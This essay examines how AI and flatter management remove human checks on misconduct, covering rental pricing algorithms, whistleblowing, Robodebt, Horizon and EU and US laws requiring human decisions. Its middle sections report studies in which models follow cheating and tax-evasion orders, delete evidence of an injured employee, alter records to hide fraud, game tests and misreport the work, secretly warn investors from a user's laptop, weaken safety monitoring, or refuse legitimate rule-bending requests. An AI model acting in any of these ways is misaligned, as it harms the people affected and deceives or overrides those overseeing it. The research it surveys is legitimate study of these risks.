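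They estimate that coordination added an average of $25 a month to rent on about 4.2 million flats in 2019. That comes to about $1.3 billion a year, although the paper gives $1.5 billion. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) also tried to isolate the effect of coordination and arrived at much higher figures. NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs* gives them as $70 a month and $3.8 billion in 2023. Those figures imply about 4.5 million flats, so nearly all of the difference between the two estimates comes from the increase per flat.

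Neither estimate proves that anyone agreed to fix prices. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the algorithms and say they do not detect an act of coordination. Pooling information can also change the rents landlords charge without any collusion. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) are trying to separate the effects of information sharing and collusion in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*.

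The federal case ended without a trial of RealPage. The Justice Department sued in August 2024 and announced a settlement in November 2025, which a judge approved in May 2026, as Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported. RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, according to Newsday. It agreed to these changes, among others:

- When recommending a rent, the software can no longer use rivals' confidential data, with narrow exceptions.
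- RealPage can train its models only on confidential data that are at least 12 months old and do not come from current leases.
- Landlords must be able to reject a recommended price, and must set their own limits if they accept prices automatically.
- Any limit on price changes has to apply equally to increases and decreases.
- A monitor will check compliance for three years.

Renters sued separately. In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settling companies listed on the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, are landlords and property managers, and they deny wrongdoing. If 4.2 million flats used the software throughout the roughly 85 months the settlements cover, the fund is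 worth about $1 per flat per month before any legal fees, compared with Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate of $25.

North Carolina was still pursuing its own claims after the federal settlement, according to WSOC-TV. A case against RealPage and several landlords also continues in the District of Columbia, where a judge has cancelled the March 2027 jury trial date, Law360 reports in *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

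The federal settlement limits the data that rivals can share through RealPage, but competing landlords can still use the same program. Pricing software may also raise prices without any shared confidential data. In a study of German petrol stations cited by Calder-Wang and Kim, Assad and colleagues found that prices rose after stations in markets with two competitors adopted pricing algorithms. Prices did not rise where a station had no competitor, which suggests that the algorithms weakened competition.

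### Why pay can rise at the top

In the rental market, landlords gained from coordination at tenants' expense. Inside a firm, managers and workers divide the gains. Luis Garicano and Esteban Rossi-Hansberg's *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy* (2006) examines this division by extending the knowledge hierarchy to a whole labour market, where people of differing ability choose how much to learn and whether to work for a manager or become one.

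The main effect of faster coordination is that each manager can support more clerks. Suppose clerks in the claims office settle 60% of claims alone and each question takes half a unit of a manager's time, so a manager can support five clerks. Each settled claim earns the firm 1, and the manager keeps what remains after paying the clerks. If a faster case file halves the time per question, she can support ten. Managers then compete for clerks, which raises a clerk's pay from 0.60 to 0.65 in this invented example.

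| | Five clerks per manager | Ten clerks per manager | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager whose team settles 90% of claims | 5 × (0.90 − 0.60) = 1.5 | 10 × (0.90 − 0.65) = 2.5 | +67% |
| Manager whose team settles 80% of claims | 5 × (0.80 − 0.60) = 1.0 | 10 × (0.80 − 0.65) = 1.5 | +50% |
| Clerk | 0.60 | 0.65 | +8% |

Everyone gains here, but the better manager gains most because she can use her knowledge on more claims. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg also find that easier communication narrows the differences in pay among workers, because a clerk gains less from knowing more than her colleagues when they can all easily ask the manager. In Farach's model, too, managers with the widest spans earn the most, though his floors eventually stop those spans from growing.

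The result changes if AI answers the questions itself. Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs added AI to this kind of model in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*. They found that AI able to work on its own benefits the most knowledgeable people, while AI that can only assist a person benefits the least knowledgeable. A clerk could therefore gain from a chatbot that helps her but lose from an agent that does her job. Both papers are theoretical, and neither measures how managers' pay has changed since firms adopted AI.

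### Pay when French firms changed their layers

Lorenzo Caliendo, Ferdinando Monte and Rossi-Hansberg tested the knowledge hierarchy on French manufacturers in *The Anatomy of French Production Hierarchies* (2015). They used occupation codes to sort each firm's employees into up to four layers, and tracked changes as firms grew or shrank.

Firms that grew a lot usually added a layer of management, and average pay in the existing layers fell. Firms that grew a little without adding a layer raised pay at every level. When firms dropped a layer, average pay in the remaining layers rose. The knowledge hierarchy model predicts this pattern because firms pay for knowledge, and workers need less of it when they gain a manager to ask and more when they lose one.

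These results don't necessarily mean that workers in firms that are now flattening will gain. The averages exclude the managers who left, and they can rise without anyone getting a raise if a firm replaces or lays off its lowest-paid staff. The prediction depends on workers taking over the managers' problem-solving. If a firm instead replaces a supervisor with a program that answers her team's questions, it doesn't need to pay the team for more knowledge. The French data end before firms had that option, and there seems to be no comparable study of firms that flattened after adopting AI.

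### Managers who lose their jobs

Much less is known about the managers who leave. The closest evidence comes from studies of workers in general. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan followed long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who lost jobs at struggling firms in the 1980s. Over the long term, they lost an average of 25% of their earnings each year. Many had worked in declining heavy industries, so a laid-off manager in a growing city might do much better.

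How a job ended also affects the next one, especially for office workers. In *Layoffs and Lemons* (1991), Robert Gibbons and Lawrence Katz found that white-collar workers whose employer had chosen to lay them off took longer to find their next job, and earned less in it, than those whose workplace had closed. Gibbons and Katz explain this by arguing that other employers suspect a firm of letting its weakest staff go first. Abolishing a whole layer of managers therefore probably harms their reputations less than asking each department to choose 15% of its managers to lay off.

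Managers may also have to accept a different kind of job. If many firms give each manager more people to supervise at the same time, there are fewer supervisory posts to move to, and experience of supervising people is worth less. Some of what a manager knows, such as whom to ask for a decision, is useful only inside one company. Researchers could measure these losses by following laid-off managers in payroll records, but job titles are a poor guide to who supervised people, and company announcements are a poor guide to whether software replaced them.

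### Fewer steps from junior to manager

Fewer management jobs also mean fewer promotions. Suppose a firm has 600 juniors and 100 supervisors, and a tenth of the supervisors leave each year. If it fills every vacancy from within, it promotes ten juniors a year, or one in 60. If it moves to 50 supervisors with teams of 12, it promotes only five a year, or one in 120. While it is shrinking to 50, if it does so by not replacing supervisors who leave, it will promote nobody for more than six years.

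Removing levels of management also affects people who keep their jobs, because in many firms the prospect of promotion is part of the reward for working hard. A firm with fewer levels may have to offer something else, such as bonuses or higher job grades that don't involve managing people. Some employees would prefer that, since skilled engineers and nurses often become managers only because it pays better.

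AI may also remove the junior jobs in which people learn. Employment has already fallen among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. In *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (2017), Garicano and Luis Rayo model an expert training a novice who cannot pay for the training and instead does useful work for low wages while learning. If software does that work more cheaply, the novice has less to offer, and the expert has less reason to teach.

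A single firm may find it sensible to stop training juniors and hire experienced people from its rivals instead. If most firms do this, there will eventually be too few experienced people to hire. If each manager supervised more people, firms would need fewer managers, which would partly offset the shortage. AI might also teach juniors faster than a busy supervisor could. Someone who started work when ChatGPT appeared has only four years of experience, so it is too early to know whether people who learn this way become good managers.

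## Which human checks disappear when there are fewer managers?

When a firm removes a manager, it loses someone who could have objected to a bad decision. A human check is a point at which a person can notice, question, refuse or report a decision, before or after it takes effect. Firms create a few of these checks on purpose, but most exist only because the work takes several people.

Suppose the sales director of a machinery company wants this year's figures to look better, and asks for contracts signed in January to carry December dates. She needs a regional manager, a contracts administrator and an accountant to go along with it. Between them they have six ways to get in her way:

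- The regional manager can refuse.
- He can agree, then leave the job at the bottom of his pile until the accounts have closed.
- The administrator can ask why, preferably in an email, and the director may decide that she would rather not answer.
- The accountant can insist on a second signature from someone outside the sales department.
- Any of them can pass the bad news up to the chief executive or the board.
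- Any of them can report it outside, to the auditor, a regulator or a journalist.

Only the second signature is likely to appear in the company's list of controls. The other five checks exist because the company employs people who understand what they are doing and would rather not take part in a fraud. If the director can tell a program to change the dates, she doesn't need anyone to agree.

Economists usually treat this interference as a loss to the firm. In Williamson's terms, a regional manager who refuses to backdate a contract causes a loss of control. Software that follows instructions more closely than managers do reduces that loss, whether or not the instructions are honest.

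A dishonest instruction is more likely to meet an objection when more people handle it. If each person has a 10% chance of objecting, independently of the others, the chance that at least one objects is 41% with five people and 19% with two. Real colleagues don't decide independently, because they fear the same boss and take their cue from one another, so the gain from having more of them is smaller than this. It may still partly explain why firms with more layers have steadier results.

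### Who exposes corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed it. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%), the regulator responsible for policing such fraud. Industry regulators and the media exposed 13% each.

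If an employee secretly tipped off a journalist, the study credited the journalist, so 17% may be too low. The sample also leaves out frauds that nobody exposed. The figure covers employees of every rank, not just managers.

Employees are good at spotting wrongdoing because they come across the evidence in their ordinary work. A clerk who types in invoices may notice that a supplier's address is also the finance director's home. Software that reads the same invoices will catch this only if someone has set it up to compare the two addresses, or if it is capable enough to flag the match as suspicious without being told to look for it.

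Employees who report fraud often suffer for it. Of those whom Dyck and colleagues could name, 82% said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed as a result. Financial rewards can offset this. In the US, people who expose fraud against the government receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers. In healthcare, where such cases are common, employees exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

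*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (Beri, 2026) found that whistleblowing had harmed people's careers in 43% to 57% of cases. Many whistleblowers had also doubted that anyone would act on their report. They tended to turn to more independent, outside bodies over time, which suggests that firms often had a chance to deal with the problem first. Firms can only do so if someone inside is willing to listen, and for most employees the nearest such person is a manager.

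### Cheating through a machine

People in a chain of command can stop a dishonest instruction only if they can see it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people ask for more cheating when they can leave the details to a machine, and whether the machine carries out the request.

The experiments used a standard test of honesty. Participants watched ten die rolls and reported the results, earning one cent for each point reported. The true rolls added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60. The 597 participants in the first study either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reporting to a simple program in one of three ways.

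| How participants reported | What cheating required | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Entering a false number | About 95% |
| By writing rules for the program | Specifying a false number for a given roll | About 75% |
| By choosing data to train the program | Picking an example in which the reports were too high | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | Moving the dial away from accuracy | About 15% |

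A second study, with 801 people, had the same four groups, but those offered a program could choose whether to use it. About half did, and their honesty followed the same pattern.

The figure for the dial needs some care because only one of the seven settings counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have been honest 14% of the time. But the cheats did not choose at random. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of them chose the maximum-profit setting, compared with the sixth expected by chance.

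The dial resembles how managers usually instruct software. They ask a pricing program for higher revenue or a scheduling program for lower labour costs, without telling it to overcharge pensioners or make breaks impossible. A regional manager given the same target would have to work out how to meet it and, at some point, tell somebody to do something dishonest.

Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in plain English for both a human agent and a language model, GPT-4. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people did not ask for significantly more from GPT-4 than from the human agent. Both kinds of agent nearly always followed honest instructions. When told to cheat as much as possible, human agents complied 42% of the time, even though they earned a bonus for following instructions, and GPT-4 complied 93% of the time.

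In a second task, participants earned money, then had to declare it and pay a 35% tax to the Red Cross. They gave slightly more dishonest instructions to machines than to human agents, asking machines to declare 82.9% of income on average and human agents 85.0%. GPT-4 carried out 61% of requests for complete evasion, compared with 26% for human agents.

If a fully dishonest instruction in the die task had to pass through two human agents who decided independently, it would get through 18% of the time. With two models that complied at GPT-4's rate, it would get through 86% of the time, and probably more often if both were copies of the same model.

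The researchers tested three warnings on four models: a reminder that dishonesty is wrong, a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting. Only the ban, added to the end of the user's instruction, made all four models mostly honest in the die task. A firm can add such a ban automatically, but it has to anticipate each kind of dishonesty and write a ban for it.

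The stakes were a few cents, and the human agents were strangers who would never deal with the person instructing them again. An employee who needs the job might comply more than 42% of the time, and one who risks prison might comply less. The gap between people and machines is better established than the compliance rate of either, because it appeared in both tasks and with all four models.

In a follow-up, *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, Purcell, Köbis and colleagues (2026) confirmed the effect with 600 people and three language models, this time with a charity bearing the loss. They then let 300 observers pay to flag a request, which cancelled the cheat's gain and gave the money to the charity. Observers flagged worse requests more often, whether a person or an AI had received them. Because people made worse requests of AI, observers flagged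 those requests more often, which fully offset the extra harm.

That is encouraging for anyone designing a safeguard, but those observers could see every instruction. When a manager sets a target in a program on her own laptop, there may be no observer. The people who used to see such instructions were mostly the subordinates who had to carry them out.

### Newer models

Several 2026 tests cover newer models than the four in the 2025 study, in settings that more closely resemble a company. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, January 2026) tested 16 models in the job of monitoring staff messages at an invented cryptocurrency firm, with instructions to protect its profits and obey its chief executive. An employee finds evidence of fraud, confronts the chief executive and then messages a colleague to say he is bleeding in the basement. The chief executive tells the AI to delete the employee's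 messages.

Twelve of the models did so in at least half of ten attempts. The other four never did, and one of them, GPT-5.2, tried to get help for the employee every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also refused every time, although it had complied with 98% of requests to cheat fully in the die task. A model's refusal over a serious crime therefore does not show how it will handle a small lie, and most misconduct in offices begins with small lies.

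Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested whether AI models would help cover up an ordinary financial fraud. In the scenario, the founder of a failed start-up has paid himself $35,000 and wants the AI agent on his laptop to help hide this from investors. The researchers ran each model 20 times and counted how often it altered company records that could have been evidence against him. DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would make models fail and tuned this one on particular models, so the results are better evidence that the behaviour happens than of how the companies rank. Some of the researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

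A model may also break rules without being told to. In *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, Ozer, Demir and Akbas (2026) gave 44 versions of six model families 60 small programming jobs each. In each job, one automatic test contradicted the written instructions. An honest programmer would fail that test and tell the client about the contradiction. Cheating rates ranged from 0% to 100% across versions. Telling the model that it had failed before, or that its developers would replace it, made little difference.

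Cheating rates could differ sharply between models released close together. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, cheated in 80% of jobs, and Claude Opus 5, released a month later, cheated in 2%. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol both came out in September and cheated in 57% and 0% of jobs, respectively. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, cheated in 90%. Rates have still fallen overall since July, and several of the newest models never cheated on these jobs, so the strongest claim one could make from the 2025 experiments, that machines simply do as they are told, is out of date.

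Uniformity remains a problem. A firm with 200 contracts administrators employs 200 people of varying honesty, and a fraud that needs all of them will probably meet someone who refuses to take part. If the firm replaces them with copies of one model, every copy has the same tendencies. This is better than the old arrangement if the model is honest, but a software update can make it more or less honest overnight without anyone at the firm choosing the change.

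Asking the model about its principles beforehand does not help much. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the dishonest shortcut in all 200 written dilemmas, then cheated in 103 of 120 programming jobs that could not be done honestly. It clearly explained the contradiction to the user in only 19 of those 103 jobs.

A refusal also doesn't prove that the model has judged the case well. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison (2026) asked models to help people get round rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by someone with no right to do so. The models recognised the problem with the rule in 57.5% of cases, but usually declined to help anyway. An experienced manager sometimes protects people by bending a rule, such as by accepting a late form from someone who has been in hospital. A model that refuses dishonest requests may also refuse to accept the late form.

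### Robodebt

Two public scandals, neither involving modern AI, show what can happen when people do object to an automated system. The Australian government used a scheme called Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Its software took a person's annual income from tax office records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

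The method fails for anyone with irregular work. Someone who earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half had an annual income of A$13,000. The software treated this as A$500 in every fortnight, including those in which she had truthfully reported earning nothing. Compliance officers used to look into such mismatches and could ask the employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the debt. The Federal Court later put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from roughly 433,000 people.

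Automation removed the compliance officer's check at the start. The Royal Commission into the scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that many people then warned of problems in other ways.

| Who objected | When | Where the objection stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Government lawyers, who advised that averaging did not fit the law | 2014 | The proposal that ministers approved in 2015 left it out |
| Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer | 2017 | Senior officials heard her concerns and carried on |
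| Terry Carney, a tribunal member who ruled that averages did not prove a debt | 2017 | The department did not appeal, so no higher body considered the question, and the tribunal did not publish his rulings |
| The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government | 2017 | Officials misled the Ombudsman's office about the legal advice |
| An outside law firm, which also advised that the method was unlawful | 2018 | The department left the advice in draft |

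All of these people noticed the problem and said so, but their objections did not reach anyone with the power to stop the scheme. The officials in between had reason not to pass them on, because the government had already counted the expected savings in its budget. The scheme ended after a recipient took it to the Federal Court in 2019 and the government conceded that her debt was unlawful.

### Horizon

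Horizon is the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the UK Post Office from 1999. Many branches belong to sub-postmasters, self-employed people who run them under contract. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office told the sub-postmaster to make up the difference. Courts convicted more than 900 people based on Horizon data, about 700 of them in cases the Post Office brought itself.

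Sub-postmasters noticed the errors almost at once because they knew what was in their own tills. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, rang the helpline 91 times. The Post Office sued him for a shortfall of about £26,000, and he also ended up owing £321,000 in legal costs. Helpline staff told many callers that nobody else was having trouble. The Post Office had records of all the complaints, but each sub-postmaster knew only about their own. Similarly, employers using pymetrics could not see that other firms had rejected the same applicant.

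The courts should have been the next check, but the Post Office was the alleged victim, investigator and prosecutor in the same cases. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held that evidence.

The check failed most clearly in 2013. That July, Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence for the prosecution had not disclosed bugs he knew about. In August, Clarke objected after hearing that someone had ordered the shredding of minutes from meetings about Horizon's faults. He did what a professional should do, but his warning about the engineer did not reach people who had been convicted until 2020, after 555 sub-postmasters had sued and the High Court had found that Horizon's errors could cause shortfalls.

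*Hiding Behind Machines* suggests why the blame went to the sub-postmasters. People have long delegated decisions partly to avoid blame, and the paper warns that when a machine fails, its human operator can become the scapegoat. The sub-postmasters operated the machines and had signed contracts that made them liable.

### When managers are the problem

Having many layers of managers did not save either organisation. A hierarchy can also cause wrongdoing. Wells Fargo, the American bank, wanted each household to hold eight of its products. Managers passed the target down to branches and pressed staff to meet it, and staff opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank later estimated that up to 3.5 million accounts might have been unauthorised. In 2020 it agreed to pay $3 billion to settle federal investigations.

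In this case, managers passed the order down effectively but were poor at reporting bad news to the top. The bank fired about 5,300 people over this misconduct between 2011 and 2016. According to its independent directors' April 2017 report, managers told a board committee in 2015 about 230 dismissals, and the board learned the full number only from the September 2016 settlement with regulators. Senior managers in the branch network had blamed each case on a dishonest employee rather than on the targets. Some staff said they lost their jobs for calling the bank's ethics line.

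A dashboard that counted dismissals automatically would have given the board the right number. Software has an advantage over managers here because it has no bonus to protect and can apply the same expenses rule to the chief executive as to a trainee. It can also keep a record of every instruction, and Köbis and colleagues accept that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. The director who had January's contracts redated gave the instruction in conversation and could deny it later, whereas a typed instruction to an AI agent has a time and a name attached.

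But Wells Fargo already had software that looked for suspicious accounts. According to a US banking regulator's 2020 charges against former executives, the bank at first investigated only the 0.01% of staff with the most suspicious figures, and later 0.05%. In a branch network of 100,000 people, that would be 10 employees, then 50. The software applied the threshold evenly, but managers had chosen it, and it hid the scale of the problem.

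Modern AI could go beyond counting and report misconduct. The essay *AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that AI systems working inside a company will be well placed to spot it, because they can read the company's files and messages, and that developers could train them to investigate further and report what they find. Some models already do this without being trained to. In 2025, after Anthropic disclosed that Claude 4 might contact the authorities about a user, the developer Theo Browne built a test of the same behaviour in other models. Willison (2025), in *How often do LLMs snitch?*, concluded that the problem was less specific to Claude than people had assumed.

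He calls it a problem, and developers mostly agree. OpenAI's published rules forbid its models from enforcing the law by whistleblowing, and under Anthropic's, Claude should raise concerns or decline to continue. Lynch and colleagues describe test runs that show why developers are cautious. In one, GPT-5.5 helped the founder send his misleading notice, worked out what he was doing and then used his laptop to warn the investors while he was away. The founder was guilty in that scenario, but a real user might have an innocent explanation that the model had not seen.

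In another of their scenarios, managers at an AI company tell a model to drop its concern about a misleading safety claim. The model could leak the evidence, but no model did so in more than three of 20 runs. Claude Opus 4.5, which could not email outsiders, instead gave the evidence to a nervous junior employee and helped her word a post to researchers at other companies. She was the only participant who could report outside the company, and also the one who could lose her career.

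An alarm also needs protection from the systems it monitors. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its AI agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring.

### What someone with nothing to lose can't supply

Software can take over some of the six checks almost completely, and others hardly at all.

| Check | What software can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
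| Second signature | Block a payment unless order, delivery and invoice match | Whoever can edit the rule can lift the block |
| Passing bad news up | Send the board the same figures as the branch | Someone chooses what to count and when to raise the alarm |
| Delaying | Hold every unusual request for two days | Urgent, honest requests wait as well |
| Asking why | Require a written reason | A plausible lie may satisfy it |
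| Refusing | Decline, if its training leads it to | The firm can switch to another model |
| Reporting outside | Very little under developers' current rules | An AI can't testify about what it saw or answer for a false accusation |

The software checks in the upper rows are probably better at catching routine errors than the human checks they replace. A tired manager signing her fortieth invoice is a poor check, whereas a program compares all forty in the same way. Deliberate wrongdoing by the people in charge is harder for software to catch because they decide how the program is set up, as in Robodebt, where the software did exactly what its owners wanted.

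The checks in the lower rows depend on people who have their own reasons to object. One reason is conscience, which probably explains most of the refusals by human agents in the die task, since refusing cost them money. Another is reputation, which matters to a barrister such as Clarke, whose career does not depend on a single client. A third is legal liability. After a 2002 US auditing standard gave accountants more responsibility for detecting fraud, the share of frauds in Dyck and colleagues' sample that auditors exposed rose from 6% to 24%. The researchers found no effect from new legal protection for employees who report fraud, which suggests that making someone answerable helps more than promising that it is safe to speak up.

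Training may give a model something that works like a conscience, and on the latest tests a few models behave better than most people would. Models still can't lose a licence or go to prison. Their developers could face penalties for what the models do, but they aren't involved in individual contracts and may never learn that someone changed the date on one.

Firms can fire employees who object, as many whistleblowers have found out. But a fired employee remembers what happened and can describe it to a journalist or a court years later. If a company replaces a model that refuses with one that complies, the only record of the refusal may be a log that the company controls.

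## Can a rule that a human must decide restore those checks?

Several laws now require a person to take part in decisions that software could make alone. They cover decisions about individuals, such as dismissals, so none of them would have required another person to handle the sales director's backdated contracts. For the decisions they cover, they try to bring back someone who can notice a mistake and refuse to go along with it.

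Consider a courier in Milan who sees a crash on his way to a customer and waits 25 minutes for the ambulance. The platform's software detects only that his phone has stopped moving, so it raises his fraud score and closes his account that evening.

### Article 22 and the Uber drivers

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives the courier a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it seriously affects him, as losing his income does. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's chamber of labour, describes this as a general ban with exceptions, such as when a contract makes the automated decision necessary or the person has explicitly consented. Even under those two exceptions, the company must let him give his side, contest the outcome and ask for a person to step in.

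A company might try to avoid the ban by having an employee approve every closure. Uber used this kind of defence in Amsterdam when four drivers sued after losing their accounts for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, an account by the law firm BDK Advokati, software flagged the drivers using dozens of rules, and two members of Uber's risk team then made the final decision. Uber's protocols required them to look at other facts too.

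The lower court accepted this defence, but the appeal court rejected it for three of the drivers in April 2023. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced those decisions, and the judges saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers. They concluded that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation by Fountain Court (2023), a London barristers' chambers. The remaining driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver first. An interview would also have saved the courier in Milan, because his fraud score included no information about an ambulance.

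Calling the software's output advice doesn't necessarily avoid the ban either. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on the score when deciding on a loan. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. By the same reasoning, a fraud score could count as the decision if managers almost always dismiss people who score above 90.

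Uber also refused to explain its fraud detection, arguing that the details were trade secrets and that disclosing them would help cheats. The appeal court found a complete refusal disproportionate. It ruled in a linked case that drivers must get enough information to understand or challenge a decision, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. In October 2023, a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

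Enforcement is slow, while the courier needs his account back within days. The Dutch regulator fined Uber six years after the French drivers complained. Uber has stopped the practices, but its appeal is still undecided, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations.

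Drivers are now trying to extend Article 22 from dismissal to pay. In the collective action in Amsterdam, WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* argues that Uber violates Article 22 each time its software sets a driver's pay or assigns a ride. Nobody could review each of Uber's 1.5 million trips an hour, so a ruling for the drivers would probably change which personal data the software may use rather than put people in charge of each fare.

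The ban itself could become weaker. AK Europa warns that the European Commission has proposed making automated decisions easier. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that a draft compromise among member states left that proposal out.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive goes further than Article 22 for people like the courier. A human being must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, even if the worker has agreed to let software decide. This also covers couriers who are genuinely self-employed. The platform has to give the courier written reasons by the day the closure takes effect. If he asks for a review, it must reply within two weeks.

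Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), a Hungarian summary of reporting by EUobserver. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had done so in part, and about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Germany had published no draft by late September, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026).

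The delay matters because a directive binds governments, so until a country passes its own law, a courier generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. The Court of Justice can fine governments that are late. Two Human Rights Watch researchers point out in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) that the court fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for delays over a different directive, on protecting whistleblowers.

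### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers ordinary employers as well as platforms. It classes software for recruitment, promotion, dismissal, task allocation and performance monitoring as high-risk, as ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence* explains. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on that output. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires employers to choose overseers with the "necessary competence, training and authority".

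These duties require oversight of a system but don't require a person to make each decision. An employer could therefore comply while software issues warnings that no manager has read, as long as someone competent oversees the process and can stop it. Article 22 would still apply to any warning with serious consequences.

The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment, which took effect six days earlier, postponed them for employment systems to 2 December 2027. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, attributes the postponement to missing technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Under that text, systems already on the market by the start date are exempt until their design changes significantly. A supplier that first sells a dismissal-scoring program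 in November 2027 could therefore sell the same version for years without meeting the new requirements.

The amendment also softened the duty to train staff. Employers must support their staff's understanding of AI, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### American states

US states have mostly required employers to disclose their use of AI rather than to have a person decide. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. He thought the bill was too broad and that the state should first see how its new privacy rules worked.

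From January 2027, those rules apply to employment decisions in which software replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. To stay outside them, a business needs a person who can interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The Amsterdam judges applied a similar test, but a Californian business that fails it can still let the software decide if it gives workers notice, an explanation and sometimes a way to opt out.

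Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and dismissal, and has banned discriminatory uses. Colorado's 2024 AI law promised people an appeal to a human reviewer where technically feasible, but legislators postponed it in 2025 before it took effect.

The outcome for a worker whom software dismisses in December 2026 therefore depends heavily on location and type of work:

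| Worker | Must a person decide? |
|---|---|
| Courier in Milan | Yes, under the directive, which Italy has implemented |
| Courier in Berlin | Only under Article 22, with its exceptions |
| Office worker in Berlin | Article 22 applies, and German law also requires a signed letter and, where there is a works council (a body that employees elect), consultation with it |
| Shop assistant in Chicago | No, but the employer must disclose its use of AI |
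| Courier in Houston | No |

The situation in the last row affects many people. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. If those answers are typical, about 15% of workers have lost access to work over something they had not done.

### Companies' own rules

Companies can also set rules for the AI itself. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. THE Journal reported that month in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and wanted a revised version to guide development from 2027.

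A model that follows this code would wait for a manager's approval instead of finding a way around it, so a legal requirement for human approval would be harder to bypass by accident. But the code gives control to whoever is using the model. If a personnel director orders 40 unfair dismissals, the director is the human in control, and the model's compliance does not protect the workers.

### Fifty-eight seconds

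Suppose the law requires a person to approve everything the software proposes, and one supervisor gets 500 proposals in an eight-hour day. If she takes no breaks, she has about 58 seconds for each. In that time she can read a courier's fraud score but can't ring him.

In 2023 ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. A doctor had signed each rejection, so on paper a qualified person had decided.

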